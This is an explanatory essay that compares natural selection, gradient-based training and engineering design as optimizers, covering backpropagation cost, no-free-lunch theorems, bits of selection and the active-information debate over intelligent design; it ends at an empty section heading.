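# Evolution, gradient descent and deliberate design compared as optimizers

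## What is being compared, and in what units?

Optimization is the search, among many candidates, for one that scores well on some measure. Natural selection searches over organisms, the algorithms that train neural networks search over a network's weights (the adjustable numbers that fix its behavior), and engineers search deliberately. All three processes produce things that random assembly almost never would. Which is strongest, and by what factor, depends heavily on what one counts, and even the ranking changes between some of the units in common use.

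Four methods recur in the comparisons. The first, blind random search, draws candidates without regard to earlier results and keeps the best one found so far. A thief who tries random settings on a four-digit lock is using this method, and needs about 10,000 tries on average.

Mutation with selection starts from a candidate that already works to some degree, makes altered copies, and uses the better ones as parents for the next round. In a colony of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic, copying errors make a few cells slightly more resistant, and those cells leave more descendants. Evolutionary algorithms run the same loop in software. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) keeps the biological terms, calling each round a generation, the random change a mutation, and the score fitness. An evolution strategy perturbs a list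 of parameters at random, scores the perturbed copies, and moves the list by the score-weighted average of the perturbations. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used one to adjust every weight of language models with billions of parameters, although most of the field had assumed the approach would fail at that size.

Gradient descent also works on lists of numbers, but it first computes how a small change in each number would affect the score, then shifts them all slightly in the direction that improves it. To fit a straight line to scattered points, for instance, it computes how the error changes with the slope and the intercept, adjusts both slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

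Deliberate design begins with a model of why candidates score as they do. An engineer choosing the depth of a rectangular beam knows that stiffness grows with the cube of the depth, calculates the depth that will carry the load, and may build only one beam.

### What the methods get to know

The objective of a search is the number to be raised or lowered. Biologists call it fitness, and machine learning researchers call it reward when higher is better and loss when lower is better. An evaluation is one measurement of the objective for one candidate. Evaluating a bacterium might take its lifetime, while evaluating a neural network takes one or more forward passes, each a run of the network from input to output.

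Optimization theory has a standard framework for describing what a method can learn from an evaluation. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed it for convex problems (roughly, problems with a single valley), and *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov et al., 2026) explains it in a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work. The method can only submit a point to an "oracle" and read the reply. A zeroth-order oracle returns the value of the objective at that point. A first-order oracle also returns the gradient, the list of derivatives with respect to every parameter. The complexity of a class of problems is the number of queries the best method needs on the worst problem in the class. Gradient descent is a first-order method in this sense, while blind random search and mutation with selection are zeroth-order because they receive only scores, or sometimes only which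 candidate did better.

Deliberate design does not fit the black-box scheme, because a designer also uses knowledge of the problem's internal structure. Mathematical optimization shows how much this can matter. Gasnikov and colleagues recount that by the early 2000s it had become clear that a family of algorithms called interior-point methods generally beat the "optimal" black-box methods wherever both applied. This did not contradict the proven lower bounds, because those cover only methods that rely solely on the oracle's replies, and interior-point methods also use the written structure of the problem.

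Counting queries ignores how much computation each query takes. If a gradient in d dimensions took d times as much computation as a function value, first-order access would be a much smaller advantage than it looks. The obvious way to estimate a gradient, nudging each parameter in turn and scoring the result, takes d + 1 evaluations, or about a billion per step for a network with a billion weights.

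### The price of a gradient

The solution is to differentiate the program that computes the objective, working backward. The program is a sequence of elementary operations, each taking a few earlier results as inputs. The forward run computes and stores these intermediate results. The reverse sweep starts at the final result, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and moves back through the program. To find the derivative of the objective with respect to an intermediate result, the sweep takes each operation that used that result, multiplies the derivative already found for the operation's output by the operation's own local derivative, and adds up the products. The sweep handles every link between operations once, so the work is proportional to the length of the program, with no separate factor of d.

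Gasnikov and colleagues illustrate this with the product of n numbers. Computing the product takes n − 1 multiplications. Each of its n partial derivatives is the product of all the numbers but one, and computing them separately takes on the order of n² operations. The reverse sweep takes on the order of n operations to compute them all. Backpropagation is the reverse sweep applied to a neural network.

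Baur and Strassen (1983) proved the classic theorem in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*. For functions built from the four arithmetic operations, computing the function together with all its partial derivatives takes at most 3 times as many operations as computing the function alone, counting only multiplications and divisions that involve no constant factor. If every arithmetic operation counts as one, the bound is 4. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states the theorem with a factor of 5 for the size of the arithmetic circuit, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts the usual computation for a full gradient at about 4 to 5 function evaluations. These figures differ because they are based on different ways of counting, and none of them grows with the number of parameters, d. This "cheap gradient" result covers only first derivatives. The standard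 bound for the full table of second derivatives is around d times the computation needed for the function.

Backpropagation needs extra memory because the backward pass uses stored results from the forward pass. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) compares this record to a tape that the backward pass reads in reverse. The memory it takes up is a serious constraint for large networks, and a method that only runs the network forward avoids this constraint.

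Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in computing for AI, counted the operations in neural networks layer by layer. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights in one matrix multiplication. The backward pass needs two multiplications of the same size, one for the derivatives with respect to the layer's weights and one for the derivatives passed to the previous layer. In deep networks trained with large batches of data, a backward pass therefore takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. The ratio is nearer 1:1 in networks with most of their computation in the first layer, which needs only one multiplication in the backward pass because no layer precedes it. With small batches, updating the weights takes a noticeable share of the operations and can raise the ratio to 3:1. Their profiler measurements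 agreed with the derivation after they corrected for some operations that the profiler had miscounted.

So computing a gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes, one for the forward pass itself and two for the backward pass. Salimans and colleagues use the same arithmetic when they write that dropping backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation per episode (one complete run of a task). The same amount of compute therefore yields either one gradient or three scores. Some authors measure the ratio directly. *EvE* (2026), which tests an evolutionary optimizer against Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, times each backward pass on the hardware being used and converts it into forward passes. The paper notes that counting only forward passes would favor whichever method backpropagates more often, because the backward passes would be left out of the total.

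### One contest, several rankings

Which optimizer does better can depend on the unit of comparison. Salimans and colleagues trained networks to play 51 Atari games with an evolution strategy and compared the results with published ones for A3C, a reinforcement learning method that uses backpropagation. The evolution strategy scored better on 23 games and worse on 28, so the two performed roughly equally well. It used more data, at 1 billion frames of play per game against A3C's 320 million. The two still needed about the same amount of computation, because the evolution strategy skipped backpropagation and the second network that A3C trains to predict rewards. Training took one hour with the evolution strategy and one day with A3C.

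Much of that last margin comes from running 720 processors in parallel. Evolution strategies are unusually easy to spread across machines because the workers need to exchange only scores, not whole gradients. In another experiment by the same authors, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. Wall-clock time is a fair measure for somebody with a deadline and a large budget, but it depends as much on the hardware as on the search.

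Generations are a worse unit still, because a generation can contain any number of candidates. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares an evolution strategy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which trains a language model by backpropagation on rewards compared within a group of the model's own answers. The settings reported there give three quite different ratios for a single task:

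| Unit | Evolution strategy | GRPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates to the weights | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| Answers scored | 600,000 | about 40,000 | about 15 |
| Arithmetic operations | 1.2 million × PL | about 323,000 × PL | 3.7 |

A forward pass takes about 2PL operations, where P is the number of parameters and L is the length of the text. The methods look nearly equal when counted in updates, but counting answers makes the evolution strategy look about four times worse than counting operations does. Each answer takes more computation in GRPO because it also needs a backward pass and a second forward pass through a reference copy of the model.

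A similar problem has appeared in systems that evolve computer programs by asking a language model to propose the changes. Papers on these systems often allow each method the same number of proposals. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that one proposal uses 23,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in the OpenEvolve system and 33,900 in AdaEvolve. A comparison at equal proposals therefore gives AdaEvolve about one and a half times as much compute. It also puts the baseline of sampling many programs from the model at a disadvantage, because sampling uses far fewer tokens per proposal. When each method gets the same number of tokens, evolution wins less often. The paper also reports, in evolution's favor, that sampling had leveled off by the end of the runs while evolution was still improving.

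### Bits of selection

All the units so far measure effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one that measures only the result. If p is the probability of getting an outcome at least as good without any optimization, the process has exerted log₂(1/p) bits. Yudkowsky calls this quantity optimization power, but "bits of selection" is plainer and does not suggest speed.

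If a breeder keeps the best of 8 offspring, one in eight does at least as well as the one chosen, so the selection is worth log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Keeping the second best would be worth 2 bits, since two in eight do at least as well. Each additional bit halves the fraction of candidates that do at least as well as the one chosen. Blind random search needs about 8 draws to reach 3 bits and about a million to reach 20.

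The figure in bits means little without its baseline. In a toy problem, the objective is the number of places in which a string of twenty zeros and ones agrees with a hidden target. A parent that scores 15 has eight offspring, each with a different position flipped. One of them scores 16 and the other seven score 14. Keeping the winner is 3 bits relative to those eight offspring. Relative to all twenty possible one-flip mutants it is only 2 bits, because the parent was wrong in five places and five of the twenty mutants would have scored 16. Relative to strings drawn at random it is 7.4 bits, since 6,196 of the 1,048,576 possible strings score 16 or more. The parent was already at 5.6 bits on this last baseline, so most of the 7.4 bits were there before the selection.

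Information gained, a different quantity, is the reduction in uncertainty about the objective or the location of its optimum. Before the eight trials, 15,504 targets were consistent with the parent's score. Afterward 495 remain, so the eight scores provide about 5 bits. A method that records only that the winning flip helped retains 2 of them. If all eight flips had failed, selection would have had no improvement to select and the objective would not have improved, but the scores would still have provided 4.3 bits about the target.

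Finally, the objective improved by one point. If each match were worth a hundred points, it would have improved by a hundred, and neither count of bits would have changed. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) regards this as a defect of Yudkowsky's measure, which gives the same credit for reaching the second best of three outcomes whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The post tries the obvious fixes, which take the size of the gains into account, but they have problems too. With one of them, adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening changes the result.

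One reader of the two posts objected that Yudkowsky's measure ignores the number of trials. It does, and Yudkowsky answered a similar point by saying that effort should be measured separately. Another reader argued that finding the right default distribution is nearly the whole problem, because the baseline has to reflect that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. The second objection seems to me more damaging when measuring evolution, because there is no agreed distribution of "unoptimized" organisms.

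### What each method needs in order to run

Blind random search needs only a way to draw candidates and a way to score them. Mutation with selection needs a population whose members differ in score and pass their differences on. In practice, a population may not vary enough. On some Atari games, Salimans and colleagues found that randomly perturbed networks tended to take one fixed action regardless of what was on the screen, which left little variation to select from until the researchers changed how the networks processed their inputs.

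Gradient descent needs an objective that is differentiable, at least nearly everywhere, and a program for computing it whose operations can be traced backward. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that if the score comes from a physical measurement or a closed simulation package, there is no record of operations to trace. A count of correct answers stays flat under most small changes to the weights and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no direction to move in. An evolution strategy can still work with such a count because it climbs a smoothed objective, the average score over random perturbations of the parameters.

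Deliberate design needs a model good enough to predict scores before anyone measures them. A designer with such a model needs very few evaluations. The engineer with the beam formula may need only one test load, though that count leaves out the experiments and mathematics that went into the formula.

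## Can optimizers be ranked at all?

An engineer can get by with one test load because beams follow the beam formula. The other methods also rely on regularities, though less openly. Breeding from the best of a litter, for example, makes sense only if good parents tend to have good offspring. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) shows that if no regularity is assumed, all searches perform equally well on average. This limits what a ranking can mean, but it does not prove that no optimizer is better than another, as people often claim.

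### The theorem and its proof

Take a finite set X of candidates, or points, and a finite set Y of possible values. A problem is any function f that gives each point a value, so there are |Y|^|X| problems in all. A search picks a point, sees its value, picks the next point using everything it has seen so far, and never picks the same point twice. Let d be the ordered list of values it has seen after m evaluations. The theorem states that for any two searches a and b, any m and any list d,

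Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every possible f. If neither search makes random choices, this means that each list of values turns up on the same number of functions for both. Any measure of performance computed from the list, such as the best value so far, then has the same distribution too. The theorem also covers searches that do make random choices.

The proof uses the fact that choosing a function uniformly at random is equivalent to rolling a fair die with |Y| faces once for each point. The probabilities are the same whether all the dice are rolled in advance or each is rolled only when the search evaluates that point. Earlier rolls therefore carry no information about the value at a new point, so every list of m values has probability 1/|Y|^m, whatever rule the search uses to choose points.

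Only eight functions assign a value of 0 or 1 to each of three points A, B and C, few enough to check by hand. The table shows when each of two searches first finds a 1.

| Values at A, B, C | Order A, B, C | Order B, C, A |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | never | never |
| 0, 0, 1 | query 3 | query 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | query 2 | query 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | query 2 | query 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | query 1 | query 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | query 1 | query 2 |
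| 1, 1, 0 | query 1 | query 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | query 1 | query 1 |

Each search finds its first 1 on the first query in four of the eight cases, on the second in two, and on the third in one. In the remaining case it never finds a 1. Choosing the next point based on earlier values does not improve these results, because every value before the first 1 is a 0, so the search follows a fixed order until then.

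Search orders with equal averages can still differ when compared function by function. The order B, C, A is faster than A, B, C on three of the functions, by one query each time. The order A, B, C is faster on only two, but one of those wins is by two queries. Wolpert and Macready call this kind of asymmetry a head-to-head minimax distinction, and someone who mainly wants to avoid large losses could reasonably prefer A, B, C. Counting wins does not produce a ranking either. By symmetry, the order C, A, B beats the order B, C, A on three functions to two, and the order A, B, C beats the order C, A, B by the same margin, so each order beats one of the others and loses to the other.

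The theorem also provides a benchmark. If a fraction q of the possible values counts as good, the chance that m evaluations find no good value is (1 − q)^m, averaged over all functions. On this average, any search gets roughly log₂ m bits of selection from m evaluations, the same as blind random search. Wolpert and Macready suggest comparing real algorithms with this benchmark, since one that improves no faster is not well suited to its problem.

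### Which sets of problems make every search equal

Nobody needs an optimizer for all possible functions, so it matters on which smaller sets all searches also perform equally. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found the exact condition in 2001, and Igel and Toussaint state it in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. If the functions in a set are equally likely, all searches perform equally on it if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values of any function in the set among its points always gives a function that is also in the set.

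The combination lock is a closed set, because exactly one of the 10,000 settings opens it and any setting could be the one. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains why cleverness doesn't help here. Even if a searcher knows how many untried points have each value, every arrangement of those values is equally likely. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of evaluations needed as (|X| + 1)/(n + 1), where |X| is the total number of points and n is the number of acceptable ones. For the lock this is 5,000.5, whatever order the thief tries the settings in.

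A thief who draws settings at random and sometimes repeats one needs 10,000 tries on average, twice as many as a thief who never repeats. The no-free-lunch theorem ranks the two equally because it counts only distinct evaluations. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that allowing repeats breaks the theorem's closure condition. Evolution repeats many evaluations, since a dividing bacterium usually produces unaltered copies of itself. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when each organism, rather than each distinct genotype, counts as a try.

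The functions on A, B and C whose values never decrease from left to right (000, 001, 011 and 111) form a set that is not closed. Because the values never decrease, a search that starts at C finds a 1 on its first query whenever there is one. Averaged over the three functions that contain a 1, the order C, B, A needs 1 query and a random order needs 1.44, while A, B, C does worse than random and needs 2.

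Closed sets are rare. With three points and two values, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions are closed. With eight points and two values, Igel and Toussaint's formula gives 511 out of 2^256 − 1, or about 4 in 10^75. The fraction they print for this case is far smaller and does not agree with their formula. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the problems people work on are not a random set, and the rare closed sets might have been the important ones.

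They also give a better argument, based on neighborhoods. Suppose some pairs of points are neighbors and others are not, and a set contains only functions whose values at neighboring points never differ by more than some limit. Suppose also that at least one function in the set has a range wider than that limit. If that function is shuffled so that its highest and lowest values are at neighboring points, it breaks the limit and falls outside the set, so the set is not closed under shuffling. Almost any bound on steepness therefore breaks the symmetry. *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) gives a more specific example, a function of six bits that is a sum of two-variable terms, and a shuffle of its 64 points that turns it into a function no such sum can represent.

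Igel and Toussaint extended the no-free-lunch theorem to cases where some functions are more likely than others. In these cases, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if any two functions that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. A probability distribution picked at random meets this condition with probability zero. When the condition fails, one method may outperform another but isn't guaranteed to, and Igel and Toussaint call this possible advantage a "free appetizer".

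### Continuous domains and self-play

The proof by dice requires the value at each point to be unrelated to nearby values, which continuous functions do not allow. Auger and Teytaud examined infinite search spaces in *Continuous lunches are free!*. When the points can be listed like the whole numbers, the natural extension of the theorem fails, but a weaker form survives. On continuous domains, they found no such theorem. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) reached nearly the same conclusion by simpler means, except for a few extreme probability models that it describes as unimportant in practice.

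The exception for continuous spaces applies less to neural networks than it appears to. Wolpert and Macready point out that a digital computer stores numbers in a fixed number of bits, so every search it runs is over a finite space. Training a network differs from guessing a lock's combination because a small change in the weights usually makes a small change in the loss, which is true on a fine grid as well as on a continuum.

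A different exception comes from games. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready consider self-play, in which players train against each other to produce a champion, and judge the champion by its worst result against any opponent. Their smallest example has two strategies, two possible replies to each, and payoffs of 1/2 or 1, which makes 16 possible games. Suppose training allows two trial matches. One method tries both replies to the first strategy, keeps that strategy if both payoffs are 1, and otherwise switches to the second. Another method tries one reply to each strategy and keeps whichever did better. The first method's champion earns 1 against every reply in 7 of the 16 games, and the second method's champion does so in 6.

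When searches select a champion for a later contest, one search can be better than another even when averaged over all possible games. The original no-free-lunch theorem does not apply because it requires performance to depend only on the values seen during the search, whereas the champion's worst result may come from a reply that nobody tried. According to Wolpert and Macready, populations in nature select no champion for a later contest, so the theorem still holds for natural coevolution as long as combinations of strategies and population frequencies never recur.

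### Does it follow that no optimizer is better?

The theorem implies that no optimizer is better than another only if the problems people face are spread evenly over all functions, or at least if each function is as likely as any other made by shuffling its values among the inputs. If this were true, hill climbing would find high values no faster than hill descending does. But most possible functions look like noise, and people don't try to optimize functions like that.

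Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) put this reply in measurable terms in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They address the related theorem for supervised learning, which states that all learners are equally accurate on unseen examples when averaged over all ways of labeling the data. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Random data almost never has a short program, since fewer than one string of bits in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. If real labels came from the uniform distribution, they would be nearly impossible to compress.

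They tested this by using trained networks as compressors. If a network predicts labels well, someone can transmit the labels as a compressed copy of the network, the code to run it, and a short correction for its errors. On most of the tabular datasets they tried, and on two standard image datasets, the total was well below the length of a plain list of labels. This rules out the uniform distribution for those data with very high confidence. They also arranged rows of tabular data as images and gave them to networks designed for images. The networks still generalized, which suggests that quite different kinds of data share some of the same simplicity.

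Labels are not objective functions, so the argument applies to optimizers only by analogy. For search itself, Streeter showed that the no-free-lunch theorem fails when the objective functions are limited to those with short enough descriptions, and also when functions with shorter descriptions are more probable.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, had already answered earlier arguments of this kind. He agrees that real problems are not uniformly distributed, but denies that this alone favors any algorithm. He starts from a formula for a search's expected performance, which is the sum, over all functions, of its performance on each function times that function's probability. A search therefore does well to the extent that it is aligned with those probabilities. A preference for short programs is one more assumption about the probabilities, and needs its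 own justification. Wolpert also proves that all searches again perform equally well if one averages over all possible probability distributions instead of over all functions. Some authors go further and use related results, under the name "conservation of information", to argue that evolution can only use information that somebody supplied.

The last result is weaker than it sounds because it weights all distributions evenly, which is no better justified than weighting all functions evenly. But his main point still holds. Functions that never decrease are about as simple as functions get, yet the order A, B, C does worse on them than random guessing. To recommend mutation with selection, or gradient descent, one must show not only that the world is simple but that it is simple in the way the method relies on, for instance that small changes have small effects.

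The justification such an assumption needs depends on what the ranking is for. Ranking methods by how well they did on problems already solved requires no prior. Applying that ranking to new problems assumes that they will resemble the old ones. This is the ordinary problem of induction, which affects every empirical science to the same degree. The compression results are evidence about the data people actually encounter, though they do not solve the problem of induction. No such evidence supports the uniform distribution.

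### What a ranking has to specify

Ranking optimizers first requires specifying a class of problems. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) makes this point about the automated design of algorithms, noting that an advantage is possible only once the class is restricted. The mathematical study of evolutionary algorithms already specifies such classes. The setup used in *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026), like the oracle framework for convex problems, counts queries on the hardest function in a stated class. It counts them until the algorithm first hits an optimum. The resulting guarantee holds for the whole class and does not involve averaging over all functions.

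Rankings also depend on the budget. On the functions that never decrease, a single query finds a 1 in three cases out of four if it goes to C, but in only one if it goes to A. After three queries, every search has checked every point, so all of them tie. *Which Optimizer, At What Budget?* (2026) compares 20 optimizers on software engineering problems with a few dozen evaluations each. It sorts them by the assumptions about the problem that would justify each method, and leaves out reinforcement learning because that needs thousands of steps. A ranking at this budget provides very little evidence about which method would win with a million evaluations.

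Finally, a ranking needs to specify what each query returns and what resources it uses. The theorem assumes that every query returns one value and that all queries count the same. Wolpert and Macready explicitly exclude running time and methods such as branch and bound, which evaluate partial solutions. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) describes a current system that departs from these assumptions in several ways. A language model proposes the structure of a solution using detailed feedback and whatever it learned in training, an ordinary optimizer tunes the numbers, and the two kinds of step use different amounts of resources. Even so, the paper reports only ties on problems where tuning the numbers gains little.

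Gradient descent is outside the theorem for the same reason, since it receives slopes as well as values. In the three-point example, suppose that a query at A also returns the difference between the values at A and B. The searcher then knows both values after one query. If A doesn't have a 1, it can go straight to B if B has one, and otherwise to C. It first meets a 1 at query one for four of the eight functions, at query two for three, and never for the one function that has no 1. This is better than any search that sees only values can do, even on the uniform average. But the advantage disappears if the reply takes as much computation as two evaluations.

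Backpropagation finds the slopes efficiently even with many parameters, but only because it can differentiate the program that computes the objective. A table of random values has no such program.

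## Does an evolutionary search only spend information it was given?

The philosopher William Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks measure a search's advantage over blind guessing in bits and call it active information. They argue that evolution cannot be the original source of these bits, and use this argument to support intelligent design, the claim that living things could not have arisen without an intelligent cause. The measure doesn't depend on that claim, and other researchers have since used it in statistics and machine learning.

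### Endogenous, exogenous and active information

*Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009) compares a blind search, which hits a target with probability p, with the search under study, which hits it with probability q. Endogenous information, −log₂ p, measures how hard the target is to find blind. Exogenous information, −log₂ q, measures how hard it remains to find for the search under study. Active information is the difference between them, log₂(q/p).

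Their example is a lock with five digits and a thief who has time to try eight different settings. The thief's chance is 8 in 100,000, which is 13.6 bits of endogenous information. If the thief learns that all five digits are even, only 3,125 settings remain and the chance rises to 8 in 3,125, or 8.6 bits. The difference of 5 bits is the active information the hint provides. A false hint makes active information negative, because the thief uses the eight tries on settings that cannot work.

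Unlike bits of selection, which describe one outcome, active information describes a search's chance of success, so it also depends on the number of tries. Compared with a single guess, 1,024 guesses have about 10 bits of active information, even if they are made with no knowledge of the problem. Only a comparison at equal numbers of tries can separate the effect of such knowledge from the effect of extra tries.

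### The weasel

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated cumulative selection with a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The phrase has 28 characters, each one of 26 letters or a space. There are 27²⁸ phrases of this length, about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, so the endogenous information is 28 × log₂ 27, or 133 bits.

Dawkins's program copied a random phrase with occasional errors and used the copy closest to the target as the next parent. Dembski and Marks analyze a simpler version that freezes every correct letter and redraws the others. Any one position is still wrong after Q queries with probability (26/27)^Q, so the chance of having the whole phrase is

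q = (1 − (26/27)^Q)^28.

After 100 queries, q is about 0.52 and the exogenous information is 0.9 bits, so the search has recovered 132 of the 133 bits. Blind search would get 6.6 bits from the same number of queries, so about 126 bits come from keeping partial successes. After 200 queries, q is above 0.98.

Freezing letters makes the problem unusually easy, because the replies show exactly which letters are right. A searcher who submitted a row of A's, then a row of B's and so on would need at most 26 queries. But selection can also work when each reply reveals much less. Dembski and Marks also analyze a search that flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change only if the string then matches the target better. Their formula gives an average of about 715 flips for a 131-bit string that starts with every bit wrong. Blind search would need more than 10³⁹ guesses.

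In the weasel program, the bits come from the scoring rule, which compares every copy with the target phrase. Dembski and Marks conclude that people should not describe evolutionary algorithms as creating new information, and that anyone who publishes a simulation should report both the difficulty of the problem and the active information. They are right about the source of the bits, since Dawkins put the target phrase into the program. But the starting phrase contained no information about the target, and the final phrase contains all 133 bits. A population can therefore gain information as long as some candidates do better than others in its environment. The disagreement is over whether somebody had to arrange that environment.

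### The search for a search

Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, extend the accounting from candidates to searches. Together with what they have said elsewhere, their argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody who knows nothing about a problem must treat all outcomes as equally probable.
2. A search that beats blind search is one of many possible searches, so something had to pick it out.
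3. Picking out such a search blindly costs at least as many bits as the search then saves.
4. The saved bits therefore came from outside the search, and ultimately from an intelligent source.

The last step appears mostly outside the technical papers. In *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them*, Felsenstein (2015) quotes a statement on Marks's website that the work "points to the need for an ultimate information source qua intelligent designer." He also quotes an interview in which Dembski calls the work intelligent design's most powerful theoretical challenge to Darwinian evolution.

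The third step depends on a theorem that Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert published in 2013. They represent each search by the probabilities of its possible outcomes and give every such distribution equal weight. By symmetry, the average chance of hitting the target is then p, the same as for blind search. At most a fraction p/q of the searches can hit the target with probability q or higher, because a larger fraction would by itself raise the average above p. Finding one of these searches blindly therefore takes at least log₂(q/p) bits, which is the active information that a search with success probability q provides.

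Finding a better search often takes much more information than this minimum. Suppose the target is one square of a 4 × 4 grid, so p is 1/16. A search that hits it with probability 1/4 has 2 bits of active information. Only about 1.3 percent of all distributions, or (3/4)¹⁵, do at least this well, so finding one blindly takes 6.2 bits. Dembski and Marks show that for a small target in a large space, the information needed to find such a search grows exponentially with its active information.

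The critics accept the theorem. In *Fitness surfaces and searches*, Felsenstein and English (2015) do not dispute the mathematics but question its relevance to biology. Dembski and Marks credit the term "conservation of information" to Tom English, later one of their main critics, who had used it for the futility of trying to design a generally superior optimizer. The name is misleading, because active information, which measures how strongly a search favors a target over the baseline, is not conserved as energy is. A search that covers only four squares of the grid has 2 bits of active information if the target is one of them, and minus infinity if the target is any of the other twelve. Averaged over all sixteen possible targets, active information is never positive, and it is zero only for blind search. Only the total probability is fixed, at 1.

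### Is the uniform baseline neutral?

For the first step, Dembski and Marks rely on Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally probable when nothing is known about them. Dembski's 2002 book *No Free Lunch* applied the same principle to fitness functions instead of searches. Häggström attacks that use of it in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005). He argues that if all fitness functions were equally probable, changing one letter of a healthy person's genome would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random, and at the human mutation rate we would all be dead.

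Dembski's answer, in his book, is that if real fitness functions don't look like random ones, a designer must have arranged them. Häggström replies that there is no special reason to expect natural laws to produce uniform distributions, which are rarely good models of physical or biological systems. Similar genomes tend to have similar fitness because similar causes tend to have similar effects. Another critic, Richard Wein, had already made much the same argument, and Dembski had dismissed it as "bogus."

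The uniform distribution includes the orderly fitness functions along with the random ones, so a defender could still call it the fairest choice under ignorance. Häggström answers with a thought experiment. Suppose a biologist measures the fitness of 1,000 pairs of neighboring genomes and finds that the two members of each pair are almost equally fit, while different pairs differ widely. This would be strong evidence that other neighbors are alike too, but under the uniform distribution it is no evidence at all. The uniform distribution therefore rules out learning from experience, which is a very strong assumption and hard to see as an expression of ignorance.

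Dembski and Marks allow other baselines, and the p/q bound still holds if p becomes the average success under the new baseline. But the number of bits left to explain can change enormously. If the baseline includes only searches in which organisms reproduce under ordinary physics, the average search already finds fit organisms far more often than blind guessing does, so fewer bits are left to explain.

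### What fitness and physics supply

Felsenstein and English make this point about the second step. Most possible searches look nothing like evolution, and some ignore fitness or prefer lower fitness. To show what a minimal evolutionary process can do, they imagine an organism with 1,000 DNA bases. In each generation, the fittest of its 3,000 one-base mutants replaces it if that mutant is fitter than the organism. The target is the fittest possible sequence.

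After one step from a random start, the organism's chance of being at the target is about 3,001 times p, whatever the fitness function. That is 11.6 bits of active information. English also simulated the case where each sequence's fitness is random and unrelated to that of any other sequence. The organism typically got stuck at a sequence fitter than 99.98 percent of all sequences.

These two results show less than they seem to. The first step compares 3,001 sequences, and 3,001 blind draws would include the target with almost the same probability. Blind search also needs only about 5,000 draws on average to find a sequence in the top 0.02 percent. When fitnesses are unrelated, the climber does no better than blind search with the same number of evaluations, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires. The results do count against the argument of Dembski, Ewert and Marks, who compare a search's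 final outcome with a single random draw. By that standard, an organism has active information if its variants differ in fitness and it keeps the better ones.

Smoothness makes a much larger difference. In the most favorable case, where the fitness function has no false peaks, Felsenstein and English count 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁷ starting sequences from which the organism reaches the target within 49 steps. This amounts to 356 bits of active information, out of 2,000 bits of endogenous information. The organism has evaluated about 147,000 sequences by then. The same number of blind draws would give only 17 bits, so the other 339 come from the shape of the fitness function.

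They attribute the smoothness of real fitness functions to physics. Forces weaken with distance, so many genes interact only weakly, and the effect of two mutations together is often predictable from the effect of each. This is a good reason to expect real fitness functions to be smoother than random ones, but it doesn't establish how much smoother. They also offer no measurement of where real organisms fall between the two extremes.

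Ewert replied that his critics had found no error in the theorems. He also argued that replication, mutation and selection are not enough without a suitable fitness function, and that explaining such a function means appealing to something beyond Darwinism, "such as laws or self-organization." In his view, a process biased toward producing birds is at least as improbable as birds themselves. Felsenstein answers that the laws can simply be the laws of physics and the self-organization can be reproduction. He and English consider whether somebody designed the laws of physics a question for cosmologists.

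Ewert is right that selection needs a suitable fitness function, but this does not make the fitness function improbable. To call it improbable, he needs a probability distribution over the ways the physical world could have been. The theorem does not provide one, and nobody has observed worlds being drawn from one. Without such a distribution, the fourth step has no support, even if the other three are correct.

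A separate problem, which English raises in *Responding to Dr. Ewert* (2015), is that the searches in the theorem determine when to stop and then return an outcome, while biological evolution does neither. One can measure the active information of a model of evolution, but the result is a property of the model, not of evolution itself. Evolution also has no fixed target, since a species can flourish without reaching the fittest possible genotype.

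Dembski still makes this argument. In a 2022 response to the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse, he wrote that natural selection "merely siphons from existing sources of information." In a 2025 monograph, *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he restates the idea as a law of nature and compares it to the second law of thermodynamics, because both describe what cannot happen. A biologist could accept the remark about siphoning, apart from the word "merely," because selection does transfer information about the environment into genomes that did not contain it before.

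### The measure without the design argument

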